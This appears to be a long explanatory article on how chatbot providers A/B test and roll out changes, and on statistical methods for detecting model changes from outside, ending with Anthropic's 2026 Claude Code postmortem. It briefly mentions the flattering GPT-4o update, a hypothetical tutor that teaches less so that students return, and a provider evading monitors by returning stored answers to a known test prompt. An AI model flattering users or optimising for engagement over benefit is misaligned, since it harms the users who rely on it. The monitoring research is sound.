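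Finally, the provider compares the groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because the provider assigns users to groups at random, a difference too large to be luck almost certainly comes from the change.

Providers can also detect very small effects. If a million people in each group rate one reply, and 80.2% of one group and 80.0% of the other give a thumbs-up, the formula from the memory test gives a z of about 3.5, which is strong evidence of a difference. An outsider comparing 20 replies of each kind could not detect a difference that small.

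### Rollouts, regions and plans

In a *staged rollout*, the provider also gives a new version to only some users, but it has already decided to release the version and is watching for faults as the share of users grows. VanHaren explains on Statsig's site that a 30% rollout takes the first 30% of buckets, so people who have the feature keep it as the percentage rises. For repeated experiments, Statsig prefers random buckets so that each experiment reaches different people.

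Other differences between users come from their plan or from a rollout rather than from chance. OpenAI's July 9, 2026 note on GPT-5.6 Sol describes both. Free and Go users did not get the model, and OpenAI warned subscribers on eligible plans that availability might vary during the rollout.

| | Who gets the new version | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | A random share of users | The provider keeps the change or drops it |
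| Staged rollout | A random share that grows | Everyone eligible gets it, unless a fault appears |
| Regional or plan difference | Everyone in a country or on a plan | It may last indefinitely |

If two subscribers on the same plan in the same country have different versions, the provider may be testing the new version or rolling it out. On the first day, a test and a rollout can look identical. If the new version disappears a few weeks later, it was probably a test, though the provider may have reversed a rollout.

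Tests also make changelog dates less useful. OpenAI's note on the February 2026 cut to ChatGPT's thinking time, for example, doesn't give the dates of the tests that led to the cut or the number of people in them. Some subscribers may therefore have had the new setting before February 3, and others may have had settings that OpenAI tried and rejected, which no changelog lists.

### The arithmetic of overlapping tests

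Suppose a provider runs 20 independent tests, each on 1% of users. The share of users in at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If a company runs 20 independent tests, each covering 1% of users, about 1.7% of users are in two or more tests. Each user is either in or out of each test, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. Among 100 million users, only about 4,300 combinations would contain anyone. If each test covered half of all users instead, every combination would probably occur, with an average of about 95 people in each.

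Overlapping tests can also combine badly. One test might limit answers to 100 words while another adds a safety warning to every medical answer. A user in both could get a medical answer that is mostly warning. Providers can prevent this by making tests mutually exclusive, so that no user is in more than one, which Statsig's software allows. Twenty such tests on 1% of users each would cover 20% of users.

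An outside tester has a different problem, which is getting into the test at all. To have a chance c of landing at least one account in a group that covers a share f of users, the tester needs this many accounts:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f)

If an experiment is shown to 1% of accounts, a tester needs 69 accounts for an even chance of having at least one in the experiment, and 299 for a 95% chance. Only about three of those 299 would be in the experiment, and the tester would still have to distinguish them from accounts whose replies differ randomly.

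The companies' rules make it harder to test for these experiments. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibit users from extracting replies automatically. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit automated access to its consumer services, with exceptions such as access through an API key. A tester who follows these rules would mostly have to type questions by hand.

### Claude Code's shorter plans

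Claude Code has a plan mode, in which it describes what it intends to do before it writes any code. In early 2026, a developer found a test of this feature in the program's code. According to *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users*, the test had four variants, which shortened plans by different amounts. The developer had the strictest variant, and Claude told them that its instructions limited plans to 40 lines and ruled out sections on context.

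The person who ran the test then explained in an online discussion that newer models need less direction, so shorter plans might let people do similar work while hitting their usage limits less often. A few thousand users had the 40-line version. Early results showed little effect on usage limits, and the tester ended the experiment.

This account is unusually complete. It includes a hypothesis, an approximate group size and a result, but Anthropic's users got it only because one of them had looked inside the software. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit decompiling its services, except where the law protects the right to do so, so most users can't safely rely on this method.

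The person who ran the test acknowledged that a plan helps the user gain confidence in what the model is about to do. But the test measured how often users hit their usage limits, which doesn't show whether they still understood the plans well enough to catch a mistake.

### A pricing test that everyone could see

In April 2026, Anthropic's public pricing page stopped listing Claude Code under the $20-a-month Pro plan and listed it only under the Max plans, which start at $100 a month. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said this was a test on about 2% of new "prosumer" signups and that existing subscribers were not affected. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) doubted the figure because everyone he had talked to saw the new page.

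Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare said that changing the public page and the documentation had been a mistake, and The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* reports that he apologized for the confusion. The Decoder treats the whole move as reversed, but Avasare's explanation covered only the public pages. Willison wondered whether the experiment was still running. If so, restoring the page had made it harder to notice.

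### OpenAI's tests of ads, apps and search

In December 2025, paying ChatGPT subscribers complained about what looked like advertisements for companies such as Peloton and Target. OpenAI replied that it was testing ways to show apps built for ChatGPT and that the suggestions had "no financial component", according to *OpenAI says it's turned off app suggestions that look like ads* (2025). Nick Turley wrote that there were no live tests of ads. In a post reproduced in TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, conceded that "we fell short" and said the company had turned the suggestions off while it made them more precise.

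OpenAI did better two months later, when it announced a test of real advertisements on February 9, 2026, the day the test began (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement said that logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans were eligible. Users who saw an ad could look up why, and paying subscribers on the other plans knew that they should not see any. Announcing the test evidently didn't make it useless, since OpenAI later expanded it, announcing pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

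In November 2026, OpenAI tested changes to ChatGPT's usage limits and search results. AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026) reports that some Pro subscribers got one shared usage meter for two parts of ChatGPT, and that OpenAI explained the likely effect on heavy users. Schwartz's *OpenAI Testing Web Results, See More & Other Search Results Formats* (2026) describes several new layouts for ChatGPT's search results, including a "see more" button on the AI's answer. Someone with that button might think ChatGPT's answers had become shorter, although clicking it would show the rest.

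### The dispute over consent

Companies regard such tests as ordinary product development. Google says so on its help page about experiments in Workspace, its office suite. It selects users of personal accounts at random and warns that the experiments are not always obvious and have no set duration. OpenAI's terms don't mention experiments, but they allow changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services". Anthropic reserves the right to modify its services at any time without notice.

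These terms probably give the companies legal permission. They are weak evidence that users have agreed to anything in particular, because few people read them and those who do learn nothing about what a test might change.

Google also argues that because an experiment is randomized, "there's no opt-in or opt-out," but a company can let people opt out first and then assign the rest at random. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, though the result might not apply to those who opted out.

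The better argument against notifying users is that it can change the result, because people who know that their replies are supposed to be shorter may rate them differently. That is a reason to withhold which version users have during the test, but not to hide that tests take place or to stay silent after they end.

Critics mainly object that testing changes to a chatbot's replies is different from testing a web page's layout. During the argument over Claude Code, one commenter compared it to photo-editing software, where silently changing the colors in a customer's saved image is more serious than moving a button because the image is what the customer came for. Others pointed out that a company trying to measure how much Claude Code helps its programmers could no longer trust its results. A test can affect one account in the same direction for weeks, which is a bigger problem for such a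 study than random variation between replies, since that averages out over many tasks.

The objection is stronger when people ask for advice or comfort. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this required great care. It also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates, letting volunteers try a model before its release. Volunteers are not typical users, so this can't replace a randomized test, but it could catch some problems before they reach other users.

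Facebook faced a similar dispute in 2014. For one week in January 2012, it had left some positive or negative posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the users' own posts would change. They changed only slightly, by about one emotional word in a thousand. When the study appeared in the journal *PNAS*, many people were outraged that Facebook had tried to influence users' moods without asking them. Facebook had relied on the data policy that everyone accepts when signing up.

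The journal published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out, though it noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects. That October, Facebook announced stricter internal review for research on sensitive topics but did not promise to ask users for consent first.

Approval by an ethics committee doesn't settle the matter either. In 2025, researchers with approval from a University of Zurich ethics committee had AI systems pose as people on a Reddit debate board without telling the participants. One Useful Thing's *Personality and Persuasion* describes the controversy that followed. The deception went much further than in a product test, since ChatGPT's users at least know they are talking to a machine.

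### When a harmful change wins

Even a fair test can lead a company to choose the worse version of a chatbot if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose 80 of 100 people get their problem solved in the first chat with the old version, and only 60 do with the new one. If everyone else comes back once, the old version produces 120 chats and the new one 140. The new version gets 17% more use because it solves fewer problems in the first chat.

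*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* gives the example of a tutor that teaches less in each session so that the student returns more often. The company could cause this without anyone intending it, just by keeping whichever version people used more.

Ratings have a similar weakness, because people give them right after a reply, before they know whether the advice was good. Users who tested GPT-4o's flattering update generally liked it.

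*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes a study in which the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. It also doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to it more. But either explanation makes use a poor measure of benefit, because a rise could come from people who are doing badly. Safety researchers proposed encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions, which would tend to lower use. OpenAI did not adopt the idea until months later.

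*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* also gives a good reason not to exaggerate the danger. Each test gives the company about one bit of information, whether to adopt a change, so even twenty tests provide far less than training on millions of ratings does. The post says that A/B tests probably had not done much to shape chatbots by then, but that their influence is expected to grow, partly because OpenAI had bought Statsig. OpenAI's job notice supports that expectation by describing the platform as a company-wide standard.

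OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. That helps with faults that staff can notice in conversation, but dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Statsig's software supports *holdouts*, groups of users who go without a set of changes while everyone else gets them. A provider could find slow harms that ratings miss by running another experiment on users, in which it kept a holdout for six months and surveyed both groups about sleep, friendships and mood.

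## Detecting a change from outside

People who suspect that a chatbot has changed usually have a few replies from before and after, often to different questions. Researchers treat this as a standard statistical problem. They send the same prompts at two different times, collect many replies each time, and test whether both sets could have come from the same *distribution*, meaning one set of possible replies with fixed probabilities. They start by assuming that the earlier distribution, P, equals the later one, Q, and look for evidence against that assumption.

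A single odd reply is almost no evidence that a chatbot has changed, because an unchanged chatbot produces odd replies too. If one reply in 200 is odd, someone who sends 100 messages has a 39% chance of seeing at least one. Among a million such users, nearly 400,000 would see one, and some of them would post about it.

### Shuffling the replies

Suppose someone asked a chatbot for a quick dinner idea ten times in March and ten times in April, and it suggested fried rice eight times in March and three times in April. A *permutation test* estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap that large. It repeatedly splits the 20 replies at random into two groups of ten and measures the gap each time. The *p-value* is the share of these splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

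A drop from eight of 10 replies to three of 10 gives a p-value of about 7%. Researchers commonly report a change only if the p-value is below 5%, so they would not report even this drop. With 20 replies each month and the same proportions (16, then 6), the p-value would be about 0.4%.

The same shuffling works for almost any measure of the gap, so the methods below differ mainly in what they collect and how they compare it. All of them need a reference sample of replies from the old version. Unless the provider still offers that version, someone must have recorded the sample before the change.

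### Comparing sampled text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared whole passages of text from two versions of a model in *Model Equality Testing*. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short piece of Wikipedia in one of five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each version, each up to 50 tokens long.

To compare two continuations, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. If each word is one token, "Try fried rice" and "Try fried noodles" match in two positions out of three. The test then combines three averages:

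D = A + B − 2C

A is the average number of matches between two replies from the first version, B is the same average for the second version, and C is the average between one reply from each. D, which statisticians call the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is A + B − 2C. Suppose A and B are both 12. If nothing has changed, C should also be about 12 and D about 0. If C is only 9, D is 6, and shuffling the replies between the two versions shows whether luck could explain a value that large.

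When Gao and colleagues quantized or watermarked a model themselves, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. It also detected light retraining more than half the time, even when the researchers had retrained the model only on code and tested it on Wikipedia text, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject a provider retrained the model on.

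"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models. The tests flagged 11 as differing from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's Llama 3 8B about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed an optimization that could alter replies. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, which the paper discloses. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the code is public, so others can repeat the audits.

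A large D doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, since two endpoints can both fail a problem in very different ways. On a set of coding problems, D explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints.

### Tracking log probabilities

Sampled text is an expensive way to learn about a model, because each token reveals only which option won the draw. Log probabilities also reveal how close the other options came. The log-probability tracking of Chauvin and colleagues uses them as follows:

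1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply.
2. Record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers that return them give between 5 and 20.
3. Repeat this, and average each token's log probability over all the requests.
4. Do the same later and compare the averages.

The measure of the gap is the mean absolute difference:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens seen, aᵢ is the earlier average for token i, and bᵢ the later one. If a token is missing from a response, the method uses the lowest value in that response instead. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3, and now have −0.7, −1.3 and −2.4. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S is 0.2. A permutation test then gives the p-value:

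p = (number of shuffles with a gap of at least S) / (number of shuffles)

Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, for the reasons given under serving software. One letter is enough because retraining or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which slightly affects its response to almost any input.

To measure how small a change the method can detect, the researchers built *TinyChange*, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. The alterations range from a single training step on one conversation to removing all the weights. The researchers used the benchmark to compare three methods on five open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The score below, called AUC, is the chance that a changed model gets a higher value than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.

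| Method | Prompts in each check | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 requests for text | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores don't prove that log probabilities work better than the quiz. The difference in cost is clear. These costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover only one request per prompt each hour, so a tester has to wait some hours for enough responses to compare.

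### What four months of monitoring found

The method is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues could run it hourly on 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
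| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten providers | 189 | 37 | 0.86 |

Hourly tests on 189 endpoints come to about 1.7 million a year, so an ordinary 5% threshold would have produced some 83,000 false alarms. The researchers instead compared each set of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule misses the tiny changes that the method can detect in the laboratory, and could miss a new version that a provider introduced gradually over several weeks, so the true number of changes may well be higher than 37.

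Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which people often choose because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. The sample explains part of this imbalance, since most of the monitored endpoints probably served open-weight models, judging by the list of providers.

The monitoring found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which is good evidence for Ted Sanders's statement that the company doesn't change models in its API over time. At the average rate, those endpoints would have had about six changes in the period, with about a 0.3% chance of none. The evidence applies to models that return log probabilities, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and doesn't cover ChatGPT. The monitoring did flag a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

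The researchers had difficulty confirming the changes. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Testers also depend on providers for their data. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own API, so checks that need only one token cost more through OpenRouter. A provider could also recognize the test prompt "x" and return a stored answer, but sending a different short prompt might expose this.

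### Prompts on which two tokens tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works nearly as well without log probabilities. The method looks for *border inputs*, prompts on which two possible first tokens are tied for the highest score.

A lower temperature increases the gap between two tokens' logits. The table shows the first token's chance of being chosen before and after a small change to the model that widens the gap by 0.01.

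| Gap between the logits | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tied) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 73% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 | 73.1% | About 100% | About 100% |
| 1.01 | 73.3% | About 100% | About 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a tester would need roughly 320,000 replies each time to notice that a token's probability had risen from 50% to 50.2%. At 0.001, the same change takes the model from choosing two tokens equally often to choosing one of them almost every time, which a handful of replies can reveal. Low temperature helps only if the tokens start out tied. If one token's logit is already higher by 1, the model chooses that token almost every time both before and after the change, so the tester sees no difference.

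The paper proves this in general. The squared signal-to-noise ratio contains the factor 1/T², which grows without limit as the temperature T approaches zero. On a tied prompt, the rest of the expression almost always stays above zero, so the ratio also grows without limit. On any other prompt, the rest shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal disappears.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the logits, and batching shifts them slightly between requests. To find border inputs, the software sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 endpoints. The software then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. If a token that used to appear about half the time stops appearing, the tie has probably broken.

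### How many samples are enough

A few samples can miss one of two tied tokens by luck. The chance that m samples all show the same token is:

2 × (1/2)ᵐ = (1/2)ᵐ⁻¹

The chance of a false alarm is 25% with three samples and 0.2% with ten. A tester who used one border input and took three samples a day would get about 91 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changed.

Combining several prompts makes this much less likely. If five independent border inputs get three samples each, the chance that all five seem to have lost their tie is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Ten samples of one prompt would give nearly as low a figure, but a real change might leave that one tie in place. In the TinyChange tests, five prompts sampled ten times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times, at the same cost. The researchers settled on five prompts with three samples each and averaged the differences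 so that the result wouldn't depend on any single prompt.

That setup scored an AUC of about 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. Model equality testing, even when adapted to zero temperature, cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. Most endpoints in the field test were cheaper than GPT-4.1, and hourly checks on them would have averaged $0.52 a year.

In that field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began sending requests for Mistral 7B Instruct to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. Two other changes involved an older DeepSeek model at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to its successor on January 23. The other two hosts may have done the same, but this is a guess from the dates.

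The border-input test's eight changes in 23 days can't be compared with the much lower rate found by log-probability tracking, because the two methods covered different endpoints and used different rules for what counted as a change. The endpoints in the border-input test were mostly cheap ones.

Border inputs don't suit every model. Amazon's endpoints for gpt-oss hid the reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the model's first token. OpenAI's API rejected custom temperatures for GPT-5, so testers couldn't lower the temperature. A change also tends to break the ties, so the tester has to find new border inputs.

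### Tests from 2026 for models that reveal less

Several newer methods need only ordinary replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks models to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors. A model asked for a random number tends to favor certain numbers, and the favorites differ between models. The test compares 50 answers to each of five prompts with 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. It combines the five results so that one very clear difference can outweigh four unclear ones.

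The researchers tried the test on 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, mostly with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. For each of the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. They designed the test to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model, but a developer could also store answers from a provider's own API and repeat the test a month later. The experiments replaced one model with another, so they don't show whether the test would detect a light retraining.

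Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compared models by their choice of tools instead of their text. They offered each model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and recorded which one it picked. These choices distinguished all 630 pairs of models they tried. They also added hidden system prompts to five unchanged models to see how often each test would wrongly report a different model. Model equality testing did so in 67% of cases and the tool test in 7%.

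The right test depends on which changes the tester wants to detect. The 67% is a serious fault for someone checking whether a reseller has swapped the model, but it is useful to someone who wants to know about any change, because a new hidden prompt is also a change.

A test that runs for months also has to deal with false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds up the evidence from successive checks and reports a change only when the total is strong enough. Each check sends 800 short requests, turns the replies into embeddings and compares them with a baseline.

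In trials on the researchers' own server, the system detected changes to the model, quantization and serving software at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, a change that log-probability tracking would miss.

The researchers publish results for commercial endpoints on a website, Stability Arena. In November 2025 they compared hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model made by Moonshot. Moonshot's own endpoint stayed stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint found another change. When an endpoint varies this much, a reported change may have no particular date or cause.

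### A positive result, and a negative one

All these tests can show that replies have changed, but not what the provider did or whether users should care. In December 2025, after Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the host Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed. At Chutes, log-probability tracking flagged an endpoint where the probabilities had not changed and only the text attached to the tokens was different, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text.

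A negative result doesn't rule out a change. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing a model equality test doesn't certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester sent. For example, a provider might change how its model responds to grief but leave its continuations of Wikipedia text nearly the same. Tests that check only the first token can also miss a change that makes replies end sooner.

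### Public benchmark trackers

Trackers that run the same exam every day measure whether the model still answers correctly, which users care about, but they need far more data to detect a small change. Chauvin and colleagues mention one, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

A tracker by Marginlab gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 tasks and to 2.3 points with 1,400 tasks. Halving the threshold takes about four times as many tasks.

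Even 2.3 points is too coarse to detect some real faults. When Anthropic's routing bug began in August 2025, it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each task had been one request and every misrouted request had failed, the pass rate would have dropped by less than a point. The routing was also sticky, so a tracker might have kept reaching unaffected servers while other people got bad results all day.

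Choosing the questions carefully makes changes easier to detect. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, describes LiveNerf, a tracker that started with 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and other subjects. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each question four times, and got about 97% of them either right every time or wrong every time. Those questions are poor at detecting changes, for much the same reason that a prompt with one dominant token is a poor border input. The tracker therefore uses 78 questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

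| Period | Accuracy on the 78 questions | Median length of output, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | 58.4% | 588 |
| Days 11 to 20 | 59.2% | 606 |
| Days 21 to 30 | 57.1% | 594 |

The standard error of each comparison with the first ten days was 1.8 points, so chance could explain the differences in both later periods. The steady output length is also weak evidence against a cut in reasoning. A drop of about 3.5 points would have been significant. That equals fewer than three more wrong answers on the 78 borderline questions, or about a tenth of a point on the original 2,336 if the other answers stayed the same. A user would almost certainly not have noticed such a drop.

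The result contradicts the common belief that models get worse a few weeks after launch, at least for this model and these questions. But LiveNerf took its first measurements about two and a half days after release, so it would have missed anything Anthropic changed before then. It also uses one fixed version of Claude Code, which makes the comparison cleaner, but people who install updates may get new instructions that the tracker never receives.

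Neither tracker measures flattery, tone or unnecessary refusals. OpenAI's own offline evaluations looked good just before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o, so a public mathematics exam would probably have missed the problem too.

### Testing a consumer app

The statistical tests above work through an API, where the tester can send hundreds of identical requests. But ChatGPT and the Claude apps add text and settings that the tester doesn't control. The date in the system prompt changes every day, so the same question asked on two different days comes with a different context. Memory can also change between checks, the router may choose another model, and the account may enter a test group. Detecting a test group could take hundreds of accounts.

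Using the API doesn't always remove these problems. In August 2025, OpenAI was adding the current date to GPT-5's context in the API too, so a very sensitive test might report a change at midnight when only the date had changed. A tester can check for this by seeing whether the reported changes come at the same hour every day.

An app user can still count some feature of the replies by hand, as in the memory test. With 20 replies each time, though, the share that show the feature has to move by about 30 percentage points for the result to be convincing. Suppose an update raised the share of replies that open with praise from 20% to 35%. The user would need about 70 replies from before the update and 70 from after to have even a 50% chance of detecting it.

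## Tracing a reported change to its cause

When users report that an assistant has changed, it is safer to narrow down the possible causes first and consult the changelogs last. Looking first for a recent changelog entry is the quickest response, but it can easily lead to the wrong answer, as it could have when OpenAI cut ChatGPT's thinking time in January 2026.

### The order of work

1. Fix the dates. Find the last good example and the first bad one. Any change that came after the trouble began can't be the whole cause.
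2. Split the reports by product, model, plan and session length, and compare each group's share of complaints with its share of users. If one product is worse while another with the same model is fine, new weights are unlikely. Trouble only in long or resumed sessions suggests a fault in how the software handles old messages. Trouble on one plan suggests a default, a limit or the router.
3. Rerun saved prompts several times each, in new chats with memory off. If the replies match the old ones, the weights, default effort and system prompt probably haven't changed in a way that matters for those questions. Memory and long conversations remain possible causes, as do the user's own files and expectations.
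4. Send the same prompts to the same model through the API, and compare the replies with earlier API replies. If they are worse too, suspect the weights or the serving software. If only the app is worse, suspect the text and settings that the app adds.
5. Vary one part at a time. Raise the effort, turn off a tool or move the task to a new conversation. A part that makes no difference is probably not the cause, although two simultaneous faults can hide each other.
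6. Match what is left against changelogs and status pages. An entry with the right date, product and symptom supports a cause, but a missing entry rules nothing out.

Some causes are on the user's side and take a minute to check. In its help pages for Claude Code, Anthropic tells users who notice worse answers to check the selected model, the effort level, how full the context is, and whether old instruction files are still loading. However, the selected model may not have done all the work. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users found that Claude Code passes some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model and shows this only in its detailed logs.

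### The three changes in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become careless and forgetful. Anthropic published its explanation on April 23, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic had traced the complaints to three separate changes, which affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents.

The first was a lower default effort level. Opus 4.6 had launched in Claude Code in February with high effort as the default, and it sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default to medium, which in its tests gave slightly worse results on most tasks with much less waiting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that, besides thinking time, effort affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work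 and how far it continues before asking the user. Lower effort can therefore look like a less capable model. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and says it reversed it on April 7.

On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug while trying to make old Claude Code sessions cheaper to resume. Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once after an hour without activity. Instead, it cleared older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. Suppose that after such a break, Claude concluded that it should leave a file alone because another program used it. A few messages later, the context would still include Claude's actions but not the reasoning behind them, so Claude might edit the file. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

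The bug also kept the servers from reusing their cached calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The bug was most likely to affect people who leave sessions open. In a blog post named after Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions on his computer and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones.

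The last change came on April 16, with the release of Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. It had found no problem in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

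Anthropic did not name that evaluation or give a margin of error, and a small drop on one test out of several could be partly due to chance. Removing the line was still sensible because doing so had little downside. One user built a successful workaround to counter this line and several other instructions, so its success does not confirm that the line did harm, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

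### One timeline

The table shows which of the three faults could affect someone using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. "Lost reasoning" applies only to sessions resumed after an hour or more.

| Dates in 2026 | Max plan, default effort | Team plan, default effort | Either plan, effort set to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Lower effort | Lower effort | None |
| March 26 to April 6 | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning |
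| April 7 to 10 | Lower effort, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning |
| April 11 to 15 | Lower effort | None | None |
| April 16 to 20 | Lower effort, length limits | Length limits | Length limits |

Sonnet 4.6 had all three faults too. Opus 4.7 could have only the length limits, because it came out on April 16.

The columns for Max and Team differ because the postmortem dates the return to high effort to April 7, but Anthropic's changelog lists the higher default on that date only for Team, Enterprise, API-key and cloud-platform users of Claude Code. Pro and Max subscribers got it in version 2.1.117, about two weeks later, as Anthropic's *Week 17 · April 20–24, 2026* (2026) confirms. A Max subscriber who relied on the postmortem could therefore have been wrong to rule out lower effort as the cause of trouble after April 7.

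On a forum, one person complained of shallow work in March and another of forgetfulness in April. A third, who had set effort to high and always started new sessions, noticed nothing until mid-April. Someone reading the posts in order would have seen a steady stream of complaints with varied symptoms, which a gradual decline of the model would also produce.

The API was unaffected because each fault lay in what Claude Code sent to it. A developer who chose the effort level, sent the full history and wrote the system prompt would not have encountered these faults. Comparing Claude Code with the API would therefore have suggested that the weights were not the cause. For the infrastructure bugs of September 2025, the same comparison would have shown problems in both, since Anthropic listed its apps and its API as affected.

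On April 16, Anthropic added a setting that lets users record the full text of Claude Code's requests to the API. Such a record would probably have shown all three faults.

### Applying the steps to the complaints

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. On April 2 she published an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. VentureBeat (2026) reports that she found Claude's estimated depth of reasoning had fallen and that Claude had begun to edit code before studying it.

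InfoQ writes that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes. They are the same kind of symptoms, but the decline Laurenzo reported began in February, before any of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, offered two other explanations. Since February 9, Opus 4.6 had decided for itself how long to think, and a display change had removed thinking from the stored files. The display change could make it look as if Claude had thought less, but it wouldn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing.

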